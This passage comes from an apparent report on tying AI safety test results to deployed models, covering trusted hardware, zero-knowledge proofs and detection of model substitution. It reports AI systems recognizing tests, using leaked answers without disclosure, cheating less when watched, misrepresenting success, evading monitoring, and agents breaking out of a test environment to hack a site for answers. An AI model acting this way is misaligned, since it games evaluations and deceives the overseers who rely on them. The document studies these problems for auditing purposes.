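Both figures would be true of the same model, and a signature would protect either from alteration, but the buyer would still have to decide which one to use. The single-try score may be enough for a tool that suggests search terms, where a person can try again. A benefits office that must treat similar applicants alike needs the stricter score. The kind of question also matters. If most of Heron's mistakes came from misreading images, the overall score might understate errors for an office that submits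 scanned forms and overstate them for one that submits only typed text. To be useful, a signed record of such a test would have to include the rule for counting a correct answer and separate scores for images and text.

### Changes between the test and everyday use

Heron's score holds only for the system prompt, filter and settings in the record, but business customers commonly replace the system prompt with their own. Anthropic's figures suggest that this could change the rate of harmful answers several-fold. Giving a model tools has a similar effect. A model that can run commands might carry out an attack that a chatbot without tools could only describe. It may also read instructions that a stranger has planted on a web page. A refusal rate from a test without tools doesn't cover either danger.

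Safeguards can even change which model answers. In Fable 5.1, separate programs called classifiers watch for risky conversations and may hand them to a less capable model. Anthropic tested this arrangement with Claude Opus 4.8 taking over after cybersecurity blocks and Claude Opus 5 after those concerning biology or AI research. It found slightly worse behavior on several measures, although the replacement models would also be less useful to an attacker. An attestation for Fable would thus have to cover three models, along with the rules for switching between them. (Secret switching by a provider is a separate problem.)

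Some testers deliberately use a setup that differs from the product. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes attacks on a simulated company network with the models' cybersecurity safeguards disabled. The institute wanted to learn what the models could do, and it warns that the results do not describe their performance in public use. An attestation that didn't mention the disabled safeguards could make the product look more dangerous than it is.

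Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples, breaks the link more completely because the old record doesn't cover the new weights. A buyer who has the files will notice that the digests differ. Other buyers rely on the seller to tell them that "Heron for Hospitals" is a retrained version of the model that Northgate tested.

Leaked answers can spoil a test without any change to the model. NIST calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task using information that the test's designers did not mean it to have. BrowseComp, for example, tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, but its answers have spread to academic papers, blog posts and discussions on code-sharing sites, where a model can find them while searching. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model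 recognized the test and decrypted its answers. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

Models don't always disclose such shortcuts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks with the solutions left within reach, and reports that the model used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1 percent of the time. An automated grader that checked only the finished code would count these tasks as solved, and an honest auditor could sign the resulting score. Private test items reduce the risk of leaks from the web and training data, but they don't help if the answer is in the test environment itself.

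### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic checks for this in audits where an automated investigator puts a model through simulated situations. A second system then reads the model's internal activity and rates signs of test awareness from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means the awareness was connected to a concrete choice by the model. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) cites the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, in which 43 percent of audit transcripts reached that level, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. Models may recognize tests more often than this, because awareness with no visible link to a choice gets a lower rating.

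The figure doesn't show how the awareness changed the model's choices, and cheema faults Anthropic for reporting neither the direction nor the size of the effect. A model might behave better because someone is watching, or it might behave worse because it concludes that nothing is real. Anthropic describes examples of this worse behavior from an early version of Mythos 5.1, which carried out some harmful requests while its internal activity suggested that it took the situation for a fake test of whether it would refuse. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its Sonnet 5 model could apparently tell tests from real use in most cases, but that this had only modestly affected its behavior so far.

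A small experiment on Fable 5.2 found a larger effect. peralice gave the model a task with a built-in temptation to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the researcher added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, an auditor whose tests are easy to recognize could report a cheating rate several times too low for Fable 5.2.

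A larger sample would not correct that error. If a model recognizes the test, thirty thousand clean answers can only bound how often it misbehaves when it recognizes a test. To learn how it behaves otherwise, auditors need records of real work or tests that are hard to tell from it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI coding agents. In around 2 percent of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in a similar share it evaded monitoring. The sessions came from a public collection and the research group's own traffic, so they may not be typical of all coding work.

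### Proofs about ordinary software

With formal verification, engineers can prove mathematically that some ordinary programs have a stated property, instead of relying on sampling. A small, well-tested program called a proof checker confirms every step of the proof. Such proofs have traditionally taken a lot of work. Those for the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

A proof of this kind can establish, for example, that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, including inputs an attacker would choose. No refusal test can guarantee a result for all such inputs. Buyers also need to trust the signer less, because they can run the proof checker themselves and get the same result. To check Northgate's result, they would have to repeat its test, and they could still get a slightly different number.

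Nobody can yet prove in this way that Heron refuses to help with cyberattacks. A proof would need a mathematical definition of "helping with a cyberattack", and none exists. The same explanation of a software flaw may help a defender or an intruder, depending on the conversation. Even with a definition, the proof would have to cover billions of weights that no programmer wrote and no one fully understands.

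Proofs about the software around the model are more promising. Alder might be able to prove that its server never sends an answer to a customer before the output filter has checked it. That would much better support the claim that a safeguard runs, but testing would still be needed to measure how often the filter misses a harmful answer.

### What narrow claims are good for

Despite these limits, a signed test result doesn't have to predict everything a model will do to be useful. "Heron is safe" is too vague to check. "Heron, with these weights and settings, refused 1,964 of these 2,000 prompts on October 1" is narrow, but another auditor with access can repeat the test and could find the claim false. Claims this specific can help with at least three kinds of decisions.

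First, a signed claim can help a buyer rule a product out. A bad result is often better evidence than a good one, because a single failure disproves a claim that something never happens, while no number of successes can prove it. If an agent cheated in 62.8 percent of runs, a buyer has reason to be wary even if the test wasn't perfectly representative. The result is a weaker warning if the tester turned off safeguards that the buyer would keep on.

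Repeated tests can also reveal change. Suppose Northgate runs the same 2,000 prompts after an update and Heron's refusal rate falls from 98.2 to 97 percent. Failures have risen from 36 to 60, more than chance would usually produce. The percentages may not match refusal rates in daily use, but the drop gives the city agency a reason to ask Alder what it changed. The comparison works only if the prompts, grading and settings stay the same, and signed digests are especially helpful for checking that.

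Finally, a buyer can have an auditor test a system on questions from the buyer's own users. The city agency could take a random sample of 3,000 questions that residents asked last year, with their permission and with personal details removed, and have Northgate grade Heron's answers. If none contained a serious error, the error rate for questions of that kind would probably be below 0.1 percent. Because the questions come from real use, the result would predict Heron's performance at the agency much better than a public benchmark score would. It would still provide little evidence about how Heron responds to people who try to mislead it, and it would become less reliable as residents' questions changed.

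People may read a narrow claim as a broad one, as SolarWinds' customers did when they took a valid signature as a sign that the software was safe. A procurement officer comparing twenty bids may see only "98.2%" and a green check mark. Northgate could reduce this risk by adding to the signed record a field that lists what the test did not cover, such as long conversations, requests in other languages, tool use, and determined attackers.

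## How can a test result be tied to the model that was tested?

Northgate's sample record starts with a digest of Heron's weights, but an auditor often can't compute one. Alder keeps the weights secret, since anyone who copied them could run Heron without paying to train it. Northgate therefore gets the same access as any customer, an internet connection to a model that Alder says is Heron. Alder could put a more cautious model behind that connection for the week of the test and supply the digest of the model it sells. Northgate would then, in good faith, sign a record that attributes the cautious model's results to the one Alder sells.

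If Northgate gave Alder the prompts so that Alder could run the test itself, Alder could train Heron on them first or change the score afterward. The city agency also has reason to doubt both companies, because Alder wants to sell Heron and Northgate may want Alder's business next year. A better arrangement would let each company keep its secret and give the agency evidence that doesn't depend on trusting either one. Researchers have tried to build this with special hardware and with mathematical proofs.

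### Remote attestation step by step

A TEE can keep a machine's owner out of a running program, and remote attestation lets a company elsewhere find out which program that is. Suppose Alder and Northgate have agreed on a program for running tests, published its source code, and rented a server with a TEE from a cloud company.

1. The chip's manufacturer has already given the chip a secret key, which should never leave it, and signed a certificate for the matching public key.
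2. When the TEE starts, the hardware computes a digest of the program before running it.
3. The program creates a fresh pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
4. Northgate sends a random number, called a challenge.
5. The chip signs a report containing the program's digest, the challenge and the fresh public key.
6. Northgate checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and looks for its own random number, which an old report would lack. It then compiles the published source code itself and confirms that the digest matches the one in the report.
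7. Northgate encrypts its prompts with the fresh public key and sends them. Only the program inside the TEE can decrypt them.

Alder makes the same checks and sends Heron's weights. Neither company has to trust the other or the cloud company's staff, but both must read the program closely enough to be sure that it won't leak their secrets. After the test, the program gives the chip the score and the digests of the weights and the test, and the chip signs a second report that includes all three.

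The chip measures only the program. The weights arrive later, so the program has to compute their digest. A program that is badly written, or written to deceive, could report the wrong digest or an invented score, and the chip would sign that too. The comparison in step 6 therefore matters as much as the signature, and the agency has to repeat it when it receives the second report.

Large models also need GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs sign reports of their own firmware and settings. The main processor and the GPU encrypt the traffic between them, so the machine's owner can't read or alter it. A relying party should check both chips' reports.

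### An audit inside a TEE

*Attestable Audits* builds three protocols on this procedure. The main one is the audit outlined earlier, in which a TEE ties a secret model and a secret test to a score. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test. The program then runs it in a sandbox, which isolates the test code from the rest of the TEE, because the auditor wrote that code and might have hidden something in it. The audit releases only one overall score, so malicious code has little room to leak the weights. The TEE publishes the signed report in a transparency log.

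An optional preparation protocol comes before the audit, because some TEEs have too little memory for a full model. A TEE compresses the model by quantization and signs a report that binds the digests of the two versions. In the third protocol, for inference (running the model for users), the TEE loads a model only if its digest matches the audited one. For each answer, it then signs a report that binds the model's digest, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. A user could take this report to a regulator to show that a model with a good score gave a bad answer.

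In the published outline of the audit protocol, the trusted execution environment (TEE) signs the digests of the model and the test but publishes the score separately, without signing it. This is probably an oversight, since the paper's text says that the signature covers the score. But in a system built exactly to the outline, a dishonest host could attach a different score to a genuine report.

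Another weakness is that a developer could repeat an audit privately and publish only the best score. The researchers ran the same compressed model on the same benchmark three times, once in a TEE and twice on ordinary processors, and it scored 51.4, 52.6 and 48.6 percent. They attribute the small differences to randomness in how the model picks its words. The log could prevent selective publication if it recorded the start of every audit as well as the result, since abandoned runs would then be visible.

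The prototype ran on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. It used Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each. The researchers gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), summaries of news articles, and toxic conversations. They measured cost and speed in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, which average about four characters in English.

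| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No TEE, 4 processor cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No TEE, 8 processor cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| No TEE, GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The paper's headline claim is that the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as running the model on a GPU, but that figure compares $2.61 with $0.12 per 100,000 tokens and leaves out the TEE. With the TEE, the cost is $5.80, or about 48 times as much as on a GPU. Most of the difference comes from running without a GPU, which Nitro Enclaves can't use. The TEE slightly more than doubles the cost. A test that produced 500,000 tokens would cost $29 instead of 60 cents, which any auditor could afford, but it would take about 75 hours instead of 41 minutes, even for a model this small.

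Amazon both designs the Nitro system and owns the servers, so the prototype offers little protection against Amazon. An auditor could repeat the test on TEEs from several manufacturers, and each relying party could choose a report it trusts. A forger would have to fake the report from whichever TEE the relying party chose, but *Attestable Audits* points out that a thief could steal the weights and the prompts by breaking any one of the TEEs.

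### Whether a test of a compressed model counts for the full one

Suppose Alder has a TEE compress Heron, Northgate tests the compressed version, and Alder keeps selling the full one. The preparation report shows that the tested model came from the full model. *Attestable Audits* goes further and treats the audit of the compressed model as a valid approximation for the full model, but its own results give mixed support for this.

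On the knowledge questions, the compressed model scored 51.4 percent and the full model 58.9 percent. Some of this gap may reflect formatting rather than knowledge, because the grading program couldn't read about a tenth of the compressed model's answers. Excluding those answers raises its score to 57.4 percent. The full model also ran with a different input length limit, so compression may not explain the whole difference.

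The two versions looked more alike on toxic conversations. The compressed model gave toxic answers to 12 of 500 prompts (2.4 percent) and the full model to 13 (2.6 percent). But by the Wilson formula given earlier, 12 failures in 500 could come from a true rate anywhere between 1.4 and 4.1 percent, so this test could easily have missed a substantial change.

The error could also hide a danger. If Northgate were testing whether Heron *can* write a working exploit, a compressed version might fail only because compression had weakened it. Deception is also possible, since researchers have built models that behave well at full precision and badly once compressed, and a dishonest developer might manage the reverse. The agency should therefore ask for a test of the version that Alder will serve, or a separate test of each version if Alder sells both.

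### Property cards, from Laminator to PAL\*M

The idea of having a TEE sign facts about a model goes back to Laminator, a system that Duddu and colleagues built. They wanted to replace the unsigned model card with a "verifiable property card", in which each entry includes its own evidence. A small program called a measurer runs inside the TEE, computes one property, and produces a signed fragment of a card in Hugging Face's existing format. The reader's software checks each fragment and assembles the card from those that pass.

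Because the fragments contain digests, a reader can join them. One might record that a model with a certain digest was trained on a certain dataset, another that 40 percent of the people in that dataset are women, and a third that the model scored 81 percent on a test. Together, they let the reader confirm, without seeing the data, that the model with that score was trained on a dataset with that proportion of women.

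A chip will sign a fragment from any measurer, even one that always outputs "99 percent accurate". Laminator therefore relies on a list, signed by someone the reader trusts, of which measurers may report which properties. In the prototype, the researchers wrote this list directly into the checking software. They tested Laminator with an Intel TEE that has no GPU. Their largest model had fewer than 15 million weights and judged from photographs whether people were under 30.

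*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, extends the approach to language models. It combines Intel's TDX, a TEE that can hold a whole virtual machine, with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The system can sign reports about training, fine-tuning, compression, test scores and chat sessions.

Large datasets were the main obstacle. A training set can exceed the TEE's protected memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could alter a record after the program had checked it. The program therefore has to measure each record at the moment of use. Training software also reads records in random order, and an ordinary digest would come out differently for every order. Chantasantitam and colleagues used a multiset hash instead, which multiplies the records' digests together:

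H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod q

Here dᵢ is the record at position i, h turns a record and its position into a large number, and q is a 2,048-bit prime number ("mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q). Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so H identifies the dataset however the program shuffles it. Without the position numbers, the machine's owner could supply record 7 when the program requested record 3, and vice versa, and H would not change. Such swaps matter because the order of the training data can affect the finished model.

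The multiset hash takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record. That is little next to the work of training on a record but a lot next to simply counting its words, as these times show:

| Task | Without signed measurements | With signed measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Computing statistics on a book collection | 332 minutes | 577 minutes |
| Training GPT-2, a small language model | 401 minutes | 425 minutes |
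| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Answering one prompt with Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds |

The first three rows are for data kept on disk. When the MMLU questions fit in protected memory, as Northgate's 2,000 prompts easily would, the measurements added only about 12 seconds to the test. The single prompt took three times as long mainly because the program had to compute a digest of the whole 15-gigabyte model. A service that did this once at startup could avoid most of the delay.

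The paper's headline figure is an overhead below 11 percent for common operations, but two of its results are slightly higher, at 11.2 percent for the MMLU test and 11.4 percent for a chat session of 50 prompts. The paper calculates the extra time as a share of the total time. Relative to the time without signed measurements, both increases are about 13 percent. None of these figures includes the overhead of the TEE itself, because the comparison machine also used one.

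Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol for logical flaws with Tamarin, a program that searches for ways to break protocols, and found that its guarantees held. The check assumes that the chips work as promised. The researchers also exclude physical attacks, such as attaching a device to the memory wiring or swapping the GPU, and leave defenses against side channels (clues such as timing that leak secrets) to others. Physical attacks are a serious concern in an audit because the developer may own the machine. If Heron ran in Alder's own data center, Alder's staff would have the access needed for such an attack, so a machine in someone else's building would be safer.

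### Models spread over several GPUs

PAL\*M works only if the model fits in the memory of one GPU, which was 94 gigabytes in the prototype. The largest models need several GPUs, and data passing between them could be exposed even if each chip were secure.

Newer hardware closes much of this gap. On NVIDIA's earlier Hopper servers, a customer who wanted several protected GPUs had to take the server's whole set. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested a newer server whose operator can divide its eight B300 GPUs into protected groups of one, two, four or eight. They ran programs on a group of two, and data moved between the GPUs at 510 gigabytes per second. They also started groups of four, but a software fault kept them from testing all eight together.

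In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on eight protected GPUs of the similar B200 type. Protection slowed a model with 229 billion weights by about 1.5 percent on four GPUs and about 3 percent on eight. With poorly chosen settings or unmodified software, the loss of speed reached 30 to 40 percent. Yin and Wang also measured losses of 13 to 27 percent at first, and recovered more than half of one loss by changing a single setting. An auditor therefore needs engineers who know these systems, or a test could take noticeably longer than necessary.

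Eight B200 GPUs have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, which is enough for a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each. Northgate could therefore test the full version of many models on a single server. Asad and Grunseid did not measure models spread over several servers, which they expect to be harder to protect. They also assumed the hardware was secure and measured only its speed.

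The signed reports do not cover the software that sets up the links between the GPUs in these servers and routes their traffic. The machine's owner runs that software. Yin and Wang found that a customer can check each GPU and the apparent state of the links, but not this software or its routing tables. Encryption on the links limits what a dishonest owner could learn or change, but a report from an eight-GPU test would still rest partly on the owner's word, and an auditor should state that in the record.

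### Proving a score mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust a chip. South and colleagues proposed this for test results in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zk-SNARKs* (2024). A zk-SNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, much as a digest does. It then runs the model on a public test and produces a proof that the committed weights gave the stated score. Anyone can check the proof quickly, without special hardware.

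To make such a proof affordable, the checker must be able to confirm a calculation without repeating it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose one step multiplies an input X, with a rows and n columns, by weights W, with n rows and b columns, to give Y. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, checks the step by picking a random number z and testing whether

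Σᵢⱼ z^(ib+j) Yᵢⱼ = Σₖ (Σᵢ z^(ib) Xᵢₖ) × (Σⱼ z^j Wₖⱼ)

The left side blends all the entries of Y into one number. The right side computes the same blend directly from X and W. If Y is correct, the two sides agree for every z. If even one entry is wrong, they can agree only for fewer values of z than Y has entries, and z comes from such a large range that hitting one of those values is practically impossible. The developer must commit to X, W and Y before learning z, because otherwise it could choose a false Y that makes the two sides agree. In one step that Wang tested, multiplying X and W in the ordinary way takes about 88 million multiplications of single numbers, while computing the blend from X and W takes about 3.8 million. Further techniques then prove that the shorter calculation is correct without revealing W.

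Hardware can hide Heron's weights from Northgate and Northgate's test prompts from Heron, but this kind of proof hides only the weights, because the developer has to run the model on the prompts to produce it. Northgate would therefore need fresh prompts for every test, and would have to get a commitment to Heron's weights before handing over the prompts. The grading needs proof as well. That is simple for multiple-choice questions, but if another language model decides what counts as a refusal, someone has to prove that model's grading too or publish the answers so that others can grade them.

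The proof may also cover a slightly different model from the original. These proof systems work with whole numbers, whereas language models normally use rounded decimals whose last digits can vary between machines. The developer therefore has to convert the model, which can change its behavior. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3 percent of positions. Behavior can also change noticeably when test scores remain similar. The whole-number version of another model, Qwen3-32B, scored only 1.7 percentage points lower than the original on 1,319 math problems, but it began 527 of its answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. As with compression, the developer should serve the version it tested, and Solberg shows that this is practical. The whole-number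 version of Qwen2.5-32B ran about as fast as a common compressed format for a single user, and at 79 percent of that format's speed for 32 users at once.

Proofs have become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a system from 2024, at 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. In November 2025, Wang adapted DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, but timed only some of its parts. The matrix multiplication described above took 57 hours on an ordinary processor. About 95 percent of that time went into proofs about the weights, and the developer could reuse those proofs for later prompts.

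A year later, Solberg proved a complete run of Qwen2.5-32B on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6 cents. At that rate, a test of 2,000 prompts with 1,000 tokens each would take about 12 hours and cost about $31. The client helps set the number that determines the random choices in the answers, so the developer can't generate many answers and prove only the best. The proofs are large, at 106 to 477 megabytes, but one processor core can check them in under a minute.

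Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, however, and about 19,000 of them would reveal a model's weights. If Alder produced a separate proof for each prompt, it would reveal Heron's weights in fewer than ten tests the size of Northgate's. The system is better suited to models whose weights are already public. Each proof takes more than 40 times as much work as the run itself, so an agency with its own GPUs could rerun the test on such a model instead, and the proof is more useful to an agency without them.

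Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system Anthropic released in 2026 that does hide the weights. It handles Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion weights that uses about 16 billion of them for each token. On one H100 GPU, it proves about 111 tokens per second when processing 24 passages at once. But each passage can have only 1,024 tokens, and by default a proof confirms just one token of the answer, the one the model rates most likely to come next. An optional setting checks every token of a reply to a looser standard. Neither system is close to covering an AI agent that works for hours, since even Solberg's longest run was 16,384 tokens.

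Proofs still require far more computation than hardware protection. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds proving times of roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. In the two systems that also reported the time for an ordinary run, proving took about 10 to 1,000 times as long. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by the model's layers, its successive stages of calculation, so that many machines can work on it at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work.

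Checking only part of the calculation takes less computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a random sample of a model's layers and includes a single run on a model with 70 billion weights. The sample must be large enough to deter cheating. If a developer altered one layer out of 80 and the checker examined eight at random, the checker would miss the change nine times in ten. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a spot check that follows a path through the model's calculations. The client can verify each proof in about 12 milliseconds, but the proof reveals the weights along its path, so a developer with secret weights could not use this method freely.

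### Hardware, proofs and human auditors compared

The traditional alternative is to give a trusted auditor inside access. Northgate's staff could visit Alder, watch the weights load, compute the digest themselves and run the test on a machine they had inspected.

| | Trusted hardware | Zero-knowledge proof | Human auditor with inside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the relying party must trust | The chip makers, the test program, and whoever can physically reach the machine | The mathematics and the proof software | The auditor's honesty, skill and independence |
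| Added cost | About 1.5 to 3 percent more computing on well-configured GPUs, plus seconds or minutes for digests | Roughly 10 to 1,000 times the computing | Staff time, travel and legal agreements |
| Model size | Prototype audits used 8 billion weights; protected servers have run models with hundreds of billions | About 400 billion weights, on short passages | Any size |
| Secrecy | Neither company sees the other's material | The weights can stay secret, but the developer sees the prompts | Depends on contracts and on how the auditor works |

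For a test like Northgate's, hardware is the most practical choice today. It is the only one of the three that protects both the weights and the prompts by technical means, and it adds little to the cost. It is most vulnerable to a developer with physical access to the machine, a risk that would justify the expense of a proof. Unlike either technology, a human auditor can notice that the prompts are too easy or that the grading program counts evasive answers as refusals.

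The methods can also be combined. A TEE could sign the score and the two digests, and Northgate could sign a separate statement, naming the same digests, that the test was suitable and that its staff had reviewed the program. An agency that received both would rely on the chip makers for the correct computation of the score and on Northgate only for its judgment.

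## How can a buyer tell that the tested model is the one answering?

Suppose the city agency buys access to Heron over the internet instead of running it on its own servers. The agency then receives only text, so it has no weights to compare with the digest in Northgate's record. The record's signature would still be valid if a different model were writing the answers.

Model substitution means giving the customer a different model from the one named, or an altered version of it. Ansari lists companies lying about which model they run as one threat to oversight of models in use. Such a company may not be the developer, since many businesses host models that others built. A swap can also happen at a reseller.

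### Fraud, compression, load balancing and updates

The best evidence of fraud concerns "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 to people who can't reach or afford the official ones. (An API lets one program send requests to another.) In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced 17 such services through the code behind 187 research papers. They tested eight models on each of three services with a fingerprinting program, which sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers looked more like those of a different model than those of the model on sale. Two services sold a "GPT-5" that resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a controlled trial, the program wrongly rejected honest services only 3 percent of the time, so 11 failures are far more than chance would produce.

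Still, a fingerprint doesn't prove which model ran or that anyone meant to deceive. Two of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger, more expensive model than the customer had ordered. A correct fingerprint doesn't prove good service either. The program correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three services, but through them the model answered only about 37 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 percent through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why.

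A provider can also save money by compressing a model without telling customers. Firm evidence of this is scarce. The nearest case concerns Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites Moonshot's finding that the versions hosted by some companies were only 61 to 72 percent similar to a reference version in how they used tools. Compression or faulty software could explain the gap.

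Load balancing, which spreads requests over many servers, can change the answers if the servers differ. In August 2025, some requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer inputs, and a routine load-balancing change made the problem worse. InfoQ (2025) reports that the error affected 16 percent of requests in the worst hour. Anthropic blamed infrastructure bugs and said it never lowers a model's quality because of demand.

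Updates can have a similar effect without changing the weights. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction limiting Claude's final responses to 100 words or less. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but broader tests later found a 3 percent drop in quality for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20, according to InfoQ (2026). Only a record that covered the system prompt, like Northgate's, would have shown the change.

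The agency's response would depend on why the answers changed. It might leave a fraudulent provider, report a routing fault, or rely on a contract that requires notice of updates. But from the answers alone, it would probably notice only that something had changed.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard dispute

A mismatch can also arise before the sale, if a developer submits one version for testing and releases another. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download and promoted its high score on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which ranked second. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which adds that the score differences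 between models were often marginal.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a customized model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's favor that the rules did not forbid custom versions and that the name included "Experimental". But Meta did not say that the score didn't apply to the downloadable model. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports these remarks and adds that LeCun had almost nothing to do with the project.

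If the score had been published with a digest of the tested model, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have used it to detect the difference, provided that Meta supplied the right digest or LMArena ran the model itself. The leaderboard, now named Arena, instead requires a developer that wants a published score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ.

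That rule doesn't stop a developer from choosing its best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticized LMArena for letting a few companies test many variants privately and release only the best performer. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answered that the policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. Arena still allows private variants but marks their scores as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model.

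### Tests that use only the answers

The simplest check is to ask the model what it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models could often name their family or developer, but correctly gave their size or compression less than 5 percent of the time. A provider can also tell a model to give a different name.

Cai and colleagues then trained classifiers, programs that sort text by its likely source, to tell four models from versions compressed to 8 bits per weight. The training used 10,000 answers from each version of each model. The classifiers were right between 48.7 and 51.7 percent of the time, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had reached about 98 percent when telling unrelated models apart. Style can thus reveal a swap to an unrelated model, but not this kind of compression. Benchmark scores were little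 more help in telling the versions apart. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent on a knowledge test, and its compressed version scored 77.8 percent.

A change this hard to detect may not matter for many uses, but a model's behavior can change while its scores stay similar, as with Solberg's whole-number models.

Statistical tests compare many answers at once. Model equality testing, for example, collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether answers from the two sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do. Cai and colleagues tried this on larger models, with only some of the answers coming from a compressed version. When that share fell to 20 percent, the test raised an alarm about 5 percent of the time, as often as it would for an honest provider. On smaller models, it usually missed the substitution even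 when every answer came from the compressed version.

The rank-based uniformity test, from Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The auditor generates many more answers, typically 100, with a trusted copy. The auditor then scores every answer by how far down the copy's list of likely next tokens each of its tokens stood. If the service's answer scores higher than 30 of the 100 local answers, its rank is 0.30. When the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. For n prompts, with the ranks sorted from r₁ to rₙ, the test measures the departure from an even spread as

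ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

A large ω² suggests that the models differ. Zhu and colleagues found that their test beat model equality testing at detecting compression, fine-tuning, hidden system prompts and complete replacement. It also works with ordinary questions, which makes it harder for a provider to recognize the test and answer it with the genuine model.

Zhu and colleagues assumed that the auditor knows the provider's settings, such as the temperature. In practice, honest providers often choose these without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026), published in October by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for this. The method starts from the idea that an unusual setting makes all the answers somewhat more or less predictable, while a substitute model produces a few answers that look very odd. The auditor runs each answer through a trusted copy and computes

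z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) ÷ √(Σₜ σₜ²)

Here sₜ measures how unlikely the token at position t is under the copy, Hₜ is the average of that measure under the copy's predictions, and σₜ² is its variance. The auditor picks the temperature that brings the sum of the z scores closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. The auditor sets the alarm threshold by running the same procedure on the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate setups. In the main trials, the threshold ranged from five to eight such answers out of 200, and a higher count raised the alarm.

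The researchers collected 143,955 answers from commercial services offering two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, and from possible substitutes. They created the dishonest cases by mixing in the substitutes' answers, so the study did not measure how often providers cheat. When about 10 percent of 200 requests went to a substitute, the method raised an alarm at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of the two older tests never detected the main substitutes under the same conditions, largely because they had to allow for the same range of honest setups.

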